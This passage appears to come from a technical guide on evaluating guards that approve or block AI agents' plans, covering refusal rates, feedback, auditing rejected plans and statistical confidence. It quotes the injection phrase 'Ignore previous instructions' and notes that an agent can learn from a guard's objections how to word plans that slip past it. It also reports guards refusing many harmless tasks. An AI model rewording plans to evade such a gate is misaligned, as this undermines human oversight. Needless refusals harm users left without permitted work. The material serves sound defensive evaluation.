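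All of these tasks contain an attack, however. In a separate test with harmless tasks, an agent based on Qwen3-32B refused 1% of them without a guard, 17% with the trained guard and 37% with the untrained one. Where attacks are rare, this 20-point difference in refusals would matter much more than the few extra attacks. With the trained guard, the four agents refused between 12.5% and 19.3% of harmless tasks. In the example with 10,000 plans, a false-alarm rate of 15% would stop about 1,500 harmless plans.

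TRIAD added an average of 5.1 seconds to each step. More than 93% of the requests for changes needed only one revision. But when a guard gives explanations of its objections, an agent can learn from them how to word a plan so that it passes.

Feedback works only if the guard recognises the danger. The attacks in the main TRIAD tests contained phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions", which are fairly easy to spot. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested harder cases, in which there is no attacker and the danger comes from the state of the computer. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, but the browser also contains other history that the agent should keep, so deleting everything would complete the task unsafely.

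Their guard explained each objection and allowed two retries before ending the task. Over 45 tasks, unsafe completions fell from 17 (37.8%) without the guard to 15 (33.3%) with it, while safe completions stayed at 62.2%. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe success and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. The sample is too small to show whether the guard helps.

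The guard's accuracy explains much of this result. It judged 79.9% of single actions correctly in a broader test, but the four guards that Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan compared judged 43% to 57% of actions correctly on these harder tasks. Plan A is closer to the browser example than to TRIAD's attacks, because nothing in its text shows that the payroll program needs one of the old files. A guard that could inspect the server would probably help more than one that only wrote better explanations.

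Simple rules can also give useful feedback. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) used rules to check for missing arguments, skipped tools and unnecessary calls. If the agent can't satisfy a check within its retries, the system blocks the call and sends a person the full history and feedback. The system recovered 19.9% of failures with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. But Naik and colleagues excluded tasks with several equally valid routes, where such rules would be more likely to reject a good one.

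Blocking can prevent attacks without making agents much less useful. In tests on two benchmarks, Zheng and colleagues found that StepGuard lowered the average success rate of attacks by 77.3% and the agents' usefulness by only 2.8 percentage points. StepGuard returns a label instead of a score, so an operator can't adjust it by moving a limit. Instead, Zheng and colleagues balanced its accuracy on safe and unsafe actions during training, by giving more weight to whichever kind it was judging less accurately. This reduced the difference in accuracy from 13 points to 8.

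### Rejected plans have no outcomes

A gate's log records the outcomes of the plans it approved, but not how the rejected plans would have turned out. If 95% of the approved plans succeed, the limit could be about right, or it could be so strict that the gate is rejecting hundreds of plans that would have worked just as well.

Refitting the scorer on this log can preserve its mistakes. Suppose the scorer gives 0.30 to every plan that uses a new archive tool, although 98% of such plans would succeed. The gate blocks them all, so no success ever enters the log to correct the score. Outcomes are also missing for plans that a reviewer refuses, where the log has only the reviewer's opinion, and for first drafts that the agent revises after feedback.

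The safest remedy is to run rejected plans in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment where they can't do real damage. The builder can run even dangerous plans there, and can run each one several times. But this takes time and computing power, and the results are only as accurate as the copy. A sandbox may not include the payroll program, for example, or a customer who replies to an email sent by mistake.

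For plans where the sandbox is unreliable, the operator can run a random sample of the rejected ones for real. This is acceptable only for low-risk plans, such as moving files that are easy to move back. The operator should judge risk by what a plan is able to damage, because using the score would assume that it is right. The sample has to be random because picking the plans that look best would make the gate seem too strict. The audit provides no evidence about irreversible plans, because the operator can't include them.

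With a random sample, the operator can estimate the results for all low-risk plans by weighting each outcome by one divided by the plan's chance of being run. Suppose the gate approves 900 of 1,000 low-risk plans, and 855 of those succeed. The operator runs each of the 100 rejected plans with a probability of 10%. Ten of them run, and eight succeed. Each of the eight stands for ten plans, so the estimate is

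(855 + 8 × 10) / 1,000 = 93.5%

The unweighted success rate in the log is 863/910, or 94.8%, which is too high because the log contains too few rejected plans.

The eight successes also suggest that about 80% of rejected plans would have worked. Rejecting such plans is still right if L is more than 4B, so this alone doesn't show that the gate was wrong. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 49% to 94%. Smaller samples make it more uncertain, because if each plan has a 1% chance of being run, one surprising result stands for 100 plans. The method also requires the system to record each plan's chance of being run when it decides, and weighting can't make up for plans whose chance was zero.

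### How many runs it takes to show that failures are rare

If a gate's approved plans fail at a rate r, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. With 300 runs and a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%. So if 300 runs produce no failures, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1%. For n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n.

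| Failures observed | Runs needed to support a rate of at most 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Supporting a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. The gate in the earlier example lets through 2.5 harmful plans in 9,455, or about one in 3,800, so confirming a rate that low would take more than 11,000 clean runs.

These numbers apply only if the runs are independent, cover the usual mix of tasks and use plans that passed the gate. Ten runs on one server, for example, don't count as ten independent runs. Someone must also check the runs for the harm, because it can happen without anyone complaining.

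This is a stronger claim than the conformal guarantee, which needs only 99 plans for a rate of 1%. That guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples the builder might have drawn, so a particular gate can have a higher rate. If no harmful plans pass in 99 runs, the operator can be 95% confident only that this gate's rate is at most 3%.

Testing harmful and ordinary plans separately takes fewer runs. A builder can collect or write 100 plans known to be harmful and count how many the gate catches. If it catches 95, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 89% to 98%. If 50 of 10,000 plans are harmful, the gate would miss between one and six of them. But plans written for the test may be easier to recognise than real ones, and the operator still has to estimate how common harmful plans are.

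### What to recheck after a change

A limit can stop working even when the model behind it still seems accurate. Li tested this with network traffic classifiers that give a set of possible labels meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. When Li ran them on traffic from another dataset, the sets never contained the right label, although the models' single best guess was still right up to 78% of the time. Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, so an operator could have noticed the fault without knowing any correct labels.

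For a plan gate, the equivalent warning is a sudden change in the share of plans it runs, refers or blocks. But a gate can also fail without such a change, so an operator should go through these checks whenever the model, tools, tasks or number of candidates changes:

1. Refer all plans that could do lasting damage to a person until the checks are complete.
2. Recalculate L and B. A new tool may be able to delete more than the old one, and new tasks may be worth more or less.
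3. Draw new tasks from current work. Have the agent draft as many candidates as it will in use, and keep the winner for each task, because more candidates can inflate the winning scores.
4. Run the winners in a sandbox, including those below the limit, and compare their scores with their success rates near the limit.
5. If the scores are wrong, recalibrate them on some of the tasks and set the limit on others.
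6. Measure the catch rate on harmful plans and the false-alarm rate on ordinary ones. Use the current share of harmful plans to work out how many alarms people will have to review.
7. Check rare and irreversible actions separately, so that a good average can't hide them.
8. Test what happens after a rejection, including whether the agent revises the plan safely, gives up or finds a way around the gate.
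9. Restart the count of clean runs at zero, because the old runs came from a different system.
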